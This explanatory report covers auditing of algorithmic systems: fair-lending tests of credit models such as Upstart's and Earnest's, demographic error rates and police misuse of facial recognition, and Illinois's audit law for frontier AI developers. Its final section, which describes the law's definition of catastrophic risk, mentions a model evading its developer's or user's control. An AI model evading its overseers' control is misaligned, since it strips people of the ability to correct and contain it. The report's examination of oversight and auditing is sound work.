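The model-risk guidance does not apply to the many companies that lend without taking deposits. Such a lender can operate without an inventory of its models or a team to validate them, and it may never have to show them to an examiner. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, can examine some of these companies. The Federal Trade Commission and the housing department have broad powers to investigate others, but those companies have not historically had routine examinations.

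Some non-banks receive indirect scrutiny through the banks they work with. Upstart, for example, runs a platform that uses AI to assess and price loans for partner banks and investors. A partner bank that follows the guidance would validate Upstart's model as a vendor product. A company that lends its own money has no partner bank to validate its model.

### What lenders owe applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers all creditors, including non-banks. Congress passed it in 1974 to prohibit discrimination based on sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and receipt of public assistance. A lender generally may not use these characteristics in a credit model, or close proxies for them, meaning variables that predict default only or mainly because they are correlated with a protected characteristic.

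A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons. An applicant who learns that the lender counted a debt they had already repaid can correct the mistake. But the reasons concern only one application, so they cannot show that the lender refuses one group more often than another.

Federal regulators long held that ECOA also prohibited disparate impact, where a neutral-looking rule disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. Testing for it means checking whether the model puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whether it serves a legitimate business need and, if it does, whether a less discriminatory alternative could serve that need.

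The CFPB abandoned this position in 2026. In April 2025 President Trump had ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed its change that November, received about 64,500 comments and adopted the proposal unchanged. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), effective 21 July, states that ECOA does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The CFPB argues that the Act lacks the language about effects found in other discrimination laws, and that the old rule rested on congressional committee reports from 1975 and 1976. One of those reports said that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices, so Congress had at least discussed the idea. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA authorises disparate-impact claims.

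Fair housing groups sued on 27 May to block the CFPB's ECOA overhaul (National Mortgage Professional, *Housing Groups Sue To Block CFPB’s ECOA Overhaul*, 2026). The case went to Judge Beryl Howell in Washington, D.C. (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, 2026).

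Lenders still have reasons to test for disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, allows disparate-impact claims. States can also enforce their own laws. ECOA itself requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, and the CFPB's rule did not remove that duty.

### A worked fair-lending test

Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants ask a lender for a personal loan, and its model approves 600 and 450 of them. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is:

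0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

The tester first checks whether chance could explain the gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap of 15 percentage points is 6.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 40 in each group, the same gap would be 1.3 times its standard error, and chance could easily explain it.

The tester then looks for a less discriminatory alternative. A computer retrains the model many times, leaving out different variables or changing the settings that control how it learns, and records each version's accuracy and impact ratio. This can work because two variables may predict default almost equally well even though one is much more closely linked to race.

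Suppose the search finds a slightly less accurate model that approves 57% of white applicants and 49% of Black applicants:

0.49 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 0.86

| | Original model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 600 | 570 |
| Black applicants approved | 450 | 490 |
| Total approved | 1,050 | 1,060 |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The alternative passes the four-fifths rule but would fail the stricter 0.90 threshold that some testers use. It approves 40 more Black applicants and 30 fewer white applicants.

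The lender first decides whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable, but in a disparate-impact lawsuit a court would make the final decision. The lender would have to show that its model serves a legitimate need, and the person suing would have to show that a suitable alternative exists. Showing that an alternative exists is very difficult without access to the model and its data, which an applicant doesn't have.

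Testers often have to estimate race because lenders may not have recorded it. The CFPB has published a method for doing this from surnames and addresses. New York City forbids auditors of hiring tools from estimating race this way.

### The Upstart monitorship

An unusually detailed public test of Upstart's credit model began with a dispute over college data. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that lenders' use of this data could make loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black colleges. Upstart disputed the findings. That December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax and two technical firms test its model. The monitors published four reports between April 2021 and March 2024.

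Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission-test scores and used graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted those incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as the rest.

The monitors found no evidence that any single variable was acting as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, but they could not rule out proxies that the model creates by combining variables. Price differences between groups were below their threshold for concern. But the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90% of the rate for white applicants. The monitors stressed that this gap did not prove a violation and that they often find similar gaps in other lenders' models. Upstart called the disparity an industry-wide challenge that reflected decades of racial inequity, according to National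 Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

The search for alternatives produced many models, and the monitors examined two of them closely. They measured accuracy with Upstart's own error score, where a lower score means a more accurate model.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
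| Impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, and at least 0.90 |
| Applicants who accept a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Investors' expected profit | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Monitors' view | Would probably have recommended it | Would not recommend it |

Model 2 was also as good as Upstart's model at identifying people who would default. (Upstart's error score covers early repayment as well, which reduces investors' profit but doesn't harm borrowers.) The profit estimates assume that Upstart's original predictions were exactly right. The monitors doubted this, because the model had overestimated defaults in the past and nobody knows how rejected applicants would have behaved.

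Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was finished, so it never had to accept or reject Model 2. The monitors instead recommended a method for testing future versions. Upstart adopted most of it, including tests before every update and a search for alternatives whenever a group's ratio fell below 0.90.

### How much accuracy to give up

The monitorship ended in a disagreement over when an alternative model is accurate enough. To illustrate, suppose a lender tests two models on the same five batches of past loans.

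| Batch | Error, original | Error, alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 484 | 4 |
| 2 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 3 | 520 | 526 | 6 |
| 4 | 490 | 495 | 5 |
| 5 | 510 | 515 | 5 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The monitors would look at how much the original's own results vary. Their standard deviation is about 15.8, so the standard error of the average is:

15.8 ÷ √5 ≈ 7

The lender was willing to use a model whose average error might be anywhere from 493 to 507. The alternative's average error is 505, so the monitors would accept it.

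Upstart would compare the models batch by batch. The alternative is worse in every batch, by a very consistent amount, so the difference is clearly not due to chance and Upstart would reject the alternative. Upstart argued that accuracy matters more to a company like itself than to an ordinary bank, because lenders and investors will take their money elsewhere if its predictions are poor.

Upstart is right that the alternative in this example is less accurate. The monitors argued that a real difference can be too small to matter, and they had some evidence. In one experiment, an alternative model was 8.9 points worse on loans from the period used to develop it but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. They advised caution about this result because they had used a simplified model and some information from the later loans had influenced the choice of variables.

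However, the monitors' range is an awkward measure of how much a loss of accuracy matters to a business. At Upstart, the range was 10 points with five batches and about 5 with fifteen, but a given loss of accuracy would cost investors the same in either case. Upstart also usually wanted an improvement of at least 1 point before it replaced a model, which suggests that it would care about a loss of 4.8 points.

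A lender could avoid some of this argument by setting a limit on lost accuracy before the search for alternatives begins. Some lenders already do, for example by rejecting any alternative more than 5% worse on a standard measure of accuracy. Some use the same limit to decide when an ageing model needs rebuilding. A lender that tolerates a 3% loss in an ageing model would struggle to call the same loss unacceptable in an alternative that benefits Black applicants.

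The monitors at Relman Colfax warned in their final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024), that lenders who insist a fairer model be as accurate as the original would rarely, if ever, adopt one, because the original has been tuned for accuracy and most alternatives will score a little worse. The monitors conceded that a court might side with Upstart. Upstart said its own approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitors did not verify this claim.

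Upstart had also proposed a special programme with lower rates for disadvantaged groups, but the monitors and the two advocacy organisations declined to endorse it. The CFPB's 2026 rule practically ends for-profit lenders' ability to offer such programmes, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), an analysis by consumer lawyers.

The reports show how much outsiders can learn when a company cooperates, but the public versions leave out many exact figures, including most impact ratios. BLDS, one of the technical firms, is now among the plaintiffs suing the CFPB over its rule.

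### Massachusetts and Earnest

States can act where federal agencies do not. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations against it (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation.

The state alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Until September 2017 its refinancing model used the average default rate among borrowers from an applicant's college, which penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Until June 2023 Earnest automatically rejected applicants who had neither citizenship nor a green card. Its policy was for staff to certify new lending criteria as fair, but its compliance officer never received a certificate.

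Earnest's refusal notices show how a lender can fail to meet its duty to give reasons. Employees chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu omitted college-related variables that the model used. If the real reason was missing, they picked another. Sometimes the software could not produce a reason, and an employee had to explain the model's decision without knowing how the model had reached it.

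The settlement, set out in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, requires much of what bank guidance only recommends. Earnest must keep an inventory of its models, test them for discrimination every year and after events such as a model update, and keep records of decisions for four years. It must stop using college default rates and school rankings. It must also review its own compliance, fix any problems and report to the state, then send further reports for three years. The state can also demand the underlying data. Earnest may hire an outside reviewer, but the settlement doesn't require it to do so or to publish its test results.

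The attorney general in effect supervised one lender for a few years. The settlement came almost eight years after Earnest stopped using the college default rate, too late to help most of the people affected. The CFPB's new rule could make similar cases harder, because the state argued partly that Earnest had violated ECOA, though it also alleged that the same practices were unfair under Massachusetts consumer protection law.

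### Whether examiners make outside audits unnecessary

Bank examiners have a regulator's usual advantages over a hired auditor, and they also see many banks' models. They can keep data confidential more easily, too. Relman Colfax found that the safeguards protecting Upstart's data made testing much slower than a confidential test by a regulator would be. A published outside audit of a large bank's default predictions would probably add little, since the bank loses money if the predictions are wrong and examiners can already check them.

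The argument is weaker for discrimination. Federal examiners may report violations to a lender through what Mayer Brown's *Fair Lending Newsletter* (2020) calls "the non-public supervisory process", so a rejected applicant cannot find out whether anyone examined the model or what they found. Many non-bank lenders have no routine examinations. Examiners also follow federal policy, which has changed. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes the new rule as one of several steps to curb fair-lending supervision and enforcement.

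Publishing loan data would give outsiders some of the information an audit would. Mortgage lenders already report individual applications, including applicants' race, and much of this data is public, so researchers can compare approval rates without a lender's permission. Upstart, the monitors and the two advocacy organisations jointly recommended similar reporting for personal loans, car loans, credit cards and student loans. Such data could reveal a ratio of 0.75, but finding the alternative model that raises it to 0.86 would still require access to the lender's model.

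## Testing and auditing facial recognition

Facial recognition is easier to test than a credit model because testers can know whether two photographs show the same person, whereas a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Government laboratories can therefore measure how often these systems fail, and for whom. Police using facial recognition have still arrested the wrong people, often after mistakes that a laboratory test would not have caught.

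### Verification, searches and the match threshold

In verification, software compares two images to determine whether they show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone with their face. Police mostly use searches, which compare one face with many. In a retrospective search, an officer compares a picture from a crime scene with a database of photographs, such as those of people taken into custody. In live facial recognition, software compares the face of everyone who walks past a camera with a watchlist of wanted people.

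The software gives each pair of images a similarity score, and the match threshold is the lowest score that counts as a match. Grother (2026), a NIST scientist, explains in the talk *Face Recognition* that the system's owner sets this threshold to carry out a policy.

A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person. In verification, the false positive rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it rejects. In a search, the false positive rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return a match, and the false negative rate is the share of searches for people in the database that fail to find them. Raising the threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives.

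An error rate that is excellent for verification can be poor for a search. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the chance that a passer-by falsely matches somebody on a watchlist of 10,000 people is:

1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

If the software treats a search as 10,000 separate comparisons, a false match rate of one in a million produces about one false alert per 100 faces, or about 600 in a crowd of 60,000. According to *FRTE Demographics*, NIST's page on differences between demographic groups, some products work differently and need separate search tests.

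### False alerts in a crowd of 60,000

Suppose that police use a better system at a railway station, and that it raises one false alert per 6,000 faces. All the figures in this example are invented. If 60,000 people walk past, the number of false alerts is:

60,000 ÷ 6,000 = 10

If 12 people on the watchlist also walk past and the system catches 80% of them, it raises 9.6 correct alerts on average, so about half of all alerts are wrong. A critic could cite that error rate, while a vendor could truthfully say that the system gave no false alert for 99.98% of passers-by. The share of alerts that are wrong depends heavily on where police put the camera. If only three listed people walked past, about 81% of the same software's alerts would be wrong.

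Now suppose that the false-alert rate is five times higher for one group, which makes up a fifth of the crowd.

| | The group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12,000 | 48,000 |
| False-alert rate | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 6,000 |
| False alerts | 10 | 8 |

The group makes up 20% of the crowd but receives 10 of the 18 false alerts, or 56%. An auditor who saw only the overall rate, about one in 3,300, would miss this. The errors may also be spread unevenly within the group, since someone who closely resembles a person on the watchlist could trigger an alert on every journey to work.

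### What NIST's tests measure

Vendors can submit their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on large collections of images that it keeps private, so vendors cannot tune their products to the test. Accuracy has improved greatly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that in March 2026 the best algorithm missed about one in 500 true matches between police mugshots, at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. With visa photographs and pictures from a kiosk camera, the leading mugshot search system missed about one in 30.

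False positive rates still differ widely between groups. NIST last updated its summary of these differences in March 2025. The Federation of American Scientists calculates that, among the ten most accurate algorithms, false positives were on average 23 times as common for people from West Africa as for people from Eastern Europe. They were 4.6 times as common for women as for men, and 2.9 times as common for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. In June 2026 Grother showed one algorithm's results for men aged 20 to 35, by country of birth. The algorithm wrongly matched two different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two born in Ghana about once in 1,550.

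These ratios are less certain than they look because results for small groups are noisy, wrongly labelled photographs can look like false matches, and cameras vary between countries. The chief scientist of a leading vendor told the Federation that his company finds differences of only about 1.5 times in practice, though the company has an interest in a low figure. False negatives vary much less between groups and have different causes. According to NIST, they depend heavily on photo quality, so a badly lit picture of a dark-skinned person may produce a miss. False positives occur even with flawless pictures, for example because the developer trained the algorithm on too few faces from one group.

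The best-known early study, *Gender Shades* (2018), tested software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, not facial recognition, and found far more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Microsoft then quickly improved its product by balancing its training data. NIST's first large study of demographic differences followed in 2019 and covered 189 algorithms. ID Tech Wire reports that some of them were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. But *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the think tank ITIF, points out that the same study found no detectable difference in false positives for some highly accurate search algorithms. Since then, some companies have narrowed their gaps in error rates between groups within two or three years, while others' relative gaps have grown.

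Grother emphasises that NIST's results are not a certificate. Vendors choose whether to take part. The demographic tests use fairly good photographs instead of surveillance footage, and they cannot cover a police force's own cameras, watchlist or threshold.

### The test of Britain's police database

The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, came closer to testing a system as police use it. In 2023 it tested the NEC NeoFace algorithm for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. It then tested the Cognitec software that officers use to search the Police National Database. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the Cognitec test, which used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody images. NPL ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

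| Threshold | Correct person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a gap that a combined rate for Black people would not show. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would lose 16 correct matches per 1,000 searches for people in the database, but would cut false results from 27 to 2 per 1,000 searches for people not in it. At 0.90, there were no false positives, but the system found only 87% of the Black volunteers it should have found, compared with 98% of the Asian volunteers.

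When police search a database for the person in a crime-scene picture, a false positive harms someone in the database who looks similar and may become a suspect. The actual database holds about 19 million images, over 100 times as many as the test database, so there are more opportunities for a false match. The test photographs were also mostly of good quality, and NPL did not examine whether officers would catch the errors.

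Police had been searching the database by face since 2013, but the government did not commission this test until late 2023. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police run about 25,000 such searches a month, at a setting that finds the right person over 99% of the time. In NPL's figures, that corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. Wilding and Boffey revealed in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

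The software was also old. Cognitec released that version in 2020 and has since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office has bought a replacement, which police forces can introduce from 2027. In November 2026, the Home Office described the new algorithm as "without bias". Its earlier, more careful claim was that the algorithm can run at settings with no significant demographic variation, but police could still choose a different setting.

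### How an accurate system can still be misused

A laboratory test examines an algorithm on chosen images. An audit of use examines what officers or shop staff did with it.

| | Laboratory test | Audit of use |
|---|---|---|
| Images | A standard set | A sample of those that users actually submitted |
| Threshold | Several, for comparison | The one in use, who set it and who changed it |
| Watchlist or database | One built for the test | Who is on it, and why |
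| People | Usually excluded | What users did after a match, and what other evidence they had |

#### Images

Grother shows that very low-resolution images can produce high similarity scores between different people, so a facial recognition system may report a strong match to the wrong person. US police arrested Christopher Gatlin for assault after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face, and he spent 17 months in jail. In another case, a surveillance picture was too poor to produce results, so a detective searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom he thought the suspect resembled.

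#### Thresholds

The American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's system, which falsely matched 28 of them with mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers had used the default threshold of 80%, although it recommended 99% for police in its instructions. The objection was fair, but a police force could also have left the default in place. Some police searches use no threshold, so the software always returns a list of the most similar faces, even if the right person isn't in the database.

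#### Watchlists

A correct alert does not show that police needed to stop the person. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, London police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching orders or notification rules. The other 79 stops would count as successes in an accuracy test. To judge whether they were justified, an auditor would have to ask the police why those people were on the watchlist.

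#### Reliance on a match

Officers are supposed to treat a match as a lead and look for other evidence. But people also struggle with the pairs of faces that software gets wrong, and they are worse at recognising faces of races other than their own. A witness's identification adds less evidence than it seems to, because the software has picked out someone who resembles the culprit. New York police have a specialist unit that reviews matches, and under their rules a match alone does not justify an arrest. They still arrested Trevis Williams after a victim picked him out of a photo line-up, although he was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described.

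By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US, mostly of Black people, had been linked to false matches. That is few compared with the 2,878 arrests New York police made using the technology in its first five years, but it includes only known cases, and a suspect may never learn that a search led to the arrest.

### Detroit's review of past cases

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft based on a shadowy image from a shop's camera. No witness was available, so they showed the video to an employee of the shop's insurance company, who picked Williams from a set of photographs. The police did not check his alibi. The police chief later called this "sloppy investigative work".

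Williams sued, and the city settled in 2024. Detroit police now need other evidence before they can put someone identified by facial recognition in a line-up. The settlement also required a review of cases since 2017 in which police had used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. Reviewers can check whether officers had independent evidence before they made an arrest, which NIST and NPL cannot do. Such a review can also help people who are already in prison. However, reviewers rely on the case files, and they may miss a search if the detective never recorded it or recorded the match simply as a witness identification.

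### What the Rite Aid order requires

Between 2012 and 2020 the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. Staff acting on false matches followed customers, told them to leave or searched them, and one of those searched was an 11-year-old girl. The FTC alleged that the company had failed to test the system's accuracy before or after installing it, enforce standards for image quality or properly train its staff. Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

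The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. The company also had to delete the customer images it had collected and any algorithms derived from them. If it uses facial recognition after the ban, or another biometric surveillance system at any time, it must test the system before launch and at least once a year. The tests must closely reproduce real conditions, including the role of staff, and measure differences between groups. Every month, Rite Aid must remove from its watchlist any image linked to two or more false results. It cannot use a system without sound scientific evidence that the system is likely to be accurate.

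These requirements are demanding, but Rite Aid would carry out the tests itself and report to its own board. According to Baker Botts' *FTC Settles with Rite Aid Over Facial Recognition*, the independent assessments mentioned in the FTC's announcement cover the company's information security programme rather than its facial recognition, with one assessment at the start and another every two years. An outside assessor could therefore confirm that Rite Aid stored images of its customers' faces securely without checking whether it matched them correctly.

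### UK law in December 2026

Britain has no specific law on police use of facial recognition. The government consulted on one between December 2025 and February 2026 and published its plans on 4 November. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and a new watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Police would have a binding code of practice, and businesses would have a separate one.

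The government's new rules for facial recognition remain plans. On 17 November, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was still waiting for the government to put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament (*Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*, 2026). He supports the plans and wants the planned watchdog to have powers to audit and inspect. But he said it was unclear what powers and resources it would get, who would judge whether each use is effective and acceptable, and how anyone would enforce the rules on businesses. The bill would apply in England and Wales (EconoTimes, *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details*, 2026). On 25 November, the Home Affairs Committee announced that MPs would examine police technology, including concerns about bias (*New inquiry*, 2026).

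Police use of facial recognition is growing, and the government has paid to triple the number of vans equipped for live use. It says their algorithm has passed independent testing, but the law does not yet specifically require testing before police use the vans.

### US state laws

US states mostly restrict how police use facial recognition. Maryland limits it to specified serious crimes and requires police to tell the defence when they have used it. Montana and Utah require warrants. These rules address misuse but do not show how often a system is wrong.

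Washington State's 2020 law requires public agencies to use only vendors that open their systems to independent tests of accuracy and of differences between groups. This gives researchers access but does not require anyone to run a test. Virginia's 2022 law requires police systems to have a NIST score of at least 98% true positives on a relevant set of images, with minimal variation between groups. A high true positive rate is not enough on its own. At a threshold of 0.70, the Cognitec system found 99.8% of the people it should have found, but it also returned a false result in a third of searches for people who weren't in the database.

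Elsewhere, a public body may avoid review altogether, as New York's motor vehicle department did by exempting its own system. In the EU, some biometric systems will need assessment by a notified body before sale, but this assessment does not cover how officers later use the systems.

### Audits as a condition of use, or a ban

San Francisco and Boston have banned police from using facial recognition, and Portland has banned private use in public places. In Britain, campaigners disagree about what a law should look like. Liberty's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* favours a model inspired by the EU's AI Act. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warns against copying that Act because its safeguards are vague or easy to get round. Statewatch wants the government to at least halt the rollout until police forces have had thorough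 data protection and privacy audits.

Making audits a condition of use would put the burden of proof on the police. Without NPL's test, the public might still not know that searches of the police database were biased. The technology also has benefits that a ban would give up. Fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, led to 173 arrests in six months, including of people wanted for rape and kidnap. (The Home Office also cites a 10.5% fall in crime there, but that alone does not show how much the cameras contributed.)

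Supporters of a ban can reply that accuracy is not their main objection. In the station example, police scan 60,000 faces to find about ten wanted people. Better software would remove the false alerts, but it would also make it easier to identify everyone at a protest. If people stay away from protests because of the cameras, accuracy tests won't measure that effect. Once a system passes an audit, police can cite the result to critics who never objected to its error rate. The audit can then make the practice look legitimate even though it didn't examine whether the practice should happen at all.

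The British case partly supports both sides. NPL found a serious bias, yet police kept using the software while they waited for its replacement, which supports the critics' fear that testing changes little. But the software did not have to pass the test for police to keep using it. Under a rule like the one in the Rite Aid order, a force without good evidence of accuracy would have to stop using the software.

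A good accuracy score does not show whether police should scan a protest, so legislators need to decide which uses are acceptable before they ask auditors how well a system works. If Parliament allows police to search custody photographs after a serious crime but not to scan crowds at protests, an auditor can check that they keep to those limits and to a safe match threshold.

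## Audit laws for developers of the most capable models

Illinois was the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under its law, each developer sets most of its own limits, including on how dangerous a model may be, and an auditor checks whether the developer keeps to them.

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for developers of the most capable models, but neither requires a yearly audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

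### Who needs an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later training, so a model that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its original training run and another 3 × 10²⁵ in reinforcement learning would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶.

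Only "large" frontier developers need an audit, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among them. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report on each new model and report serious incidents. The wholesaler that runs C, the purchasing agent, has no duties under the Act because it only uses a model that somebody else trained.

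The Act covers work that takes place only partly in Illinois, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first counts as large, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the public may not see a report until well into 2028.

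### Compliance is different from safety

From 2028, every large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

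The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it reduces the danger, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages models that only its own staff use. The Act doesn't set an acceptable level of danger, but it requires the developer to comply with its own framework. An audit of compliance with this part of the Act therefore also checks whether the developer did what it said it would do.

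Suppose one developer's framework allows the release of a model that can complete up to 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and another's allows only 20%. Both release a model that completes 40%. The first developer kept to its framework and can get a clean report. The second developer's auditor must report the deviation if it is material, although the model is no more dangerous than the first developer's. The second developer could avoid the same finding next year by raising its limit to 50%. It would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which would at least let critics object.

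A clean audit report therefore does not show that a model is safe, and the Act gives developers some reason to make modest or vague promises. An audit can still reveal that a developer skipped tests it had promised to run before its own staff used a model widely, which outsiders currently have little chance of discovering.

Under the Act, the framework should also describe how the developer uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks, and developers must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in testing each new model. But the Act sets no minimum amount of outside testing, and the compliance auditor does not have to test the model.

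News coverage has blurred this distinction. The Washington Examiner's headline used the phrase "safety audits of AI models", which suggests that auditors will determine whether the models are safe. A developer that advertised its audit in the same way could violate the Act, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they are reasonable and made in good faith.

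The audit also covers only the Act's section on frameworks, model reports and public statements. It does not cover the section that requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or the one that protects whistleblowers. The auditor would check the developer's procedures for handling incidents, since the framework must include them, but the Act does not require an opinion on whether the developer reported every incident to the state.

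### What the auditor may see

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The text doesn't mention model weights or staff interviews. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, for example to check whether employees followed the framework, but the Act names nobody to settle such a dispute.

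The developer may impose security rules to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can require the auditor to work on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and accept limits on taking notes or on copying, keeping or removing materials. These rules resemble the secure-room arrangements that Casper and colleagues recommend. But an auditor who read 400 pages of test results without being allowed to take notes would struggle to support its conclusions later, or to let a second auditor check them.

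### Independence and fees

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. It cannot hire a firm if either has a financial interest in the other, and it cannot make any part of the fee depend on the audit's result.

The Act does not define "financial interest". It doesn't expressly prevent the auditor from selling the developer other services or seeking to be rehired the next year. It has no cooling-off period for staff who move between the auditor and the developer. Nobody re-checks a sample of the audits, whereas independent experts did so in the Gujarat trial.

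The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm that has hired such specialists on contract could meet these competence requirements.

### The report and the penalties

The audit report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the requirements
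- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommended improvements
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given named senior staff real authority over them
- the audit team, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the method and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature.

Unlike a bias audit in New York City, this audit must reach a conclusion, but the Act leaves the auditor some discretion by not defining "substantially." The assessment of internal controls may be the most informative part, because an auditor could report that a developer followed its framework but relied on one overworked employee to check compliance.

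Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also get a redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may still apply the redactions, so officials may not see the auditor's description of a security weakness. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years after that.

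Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Failing to have an audit or to follow the framework is a violation. A bad audit report is not itself a violation, but the Attorney General could use it as evidence of one.

These fines are small for the companies involved. For the smallest developer the audit duty can apply to, with $500 million in revenue, the first fine of $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. That fine is also no more than Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a single audit at their second assurance level, so a company that cared only about the first fine could save money by skipping a thorough audit. It could save even more, while complying with the law, by buying a shallow audit, since the Act sets no assurance level. Bad publicity and the higher fines for later violations give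 developers stronger reasons to comply.

### If Congress passes its own law

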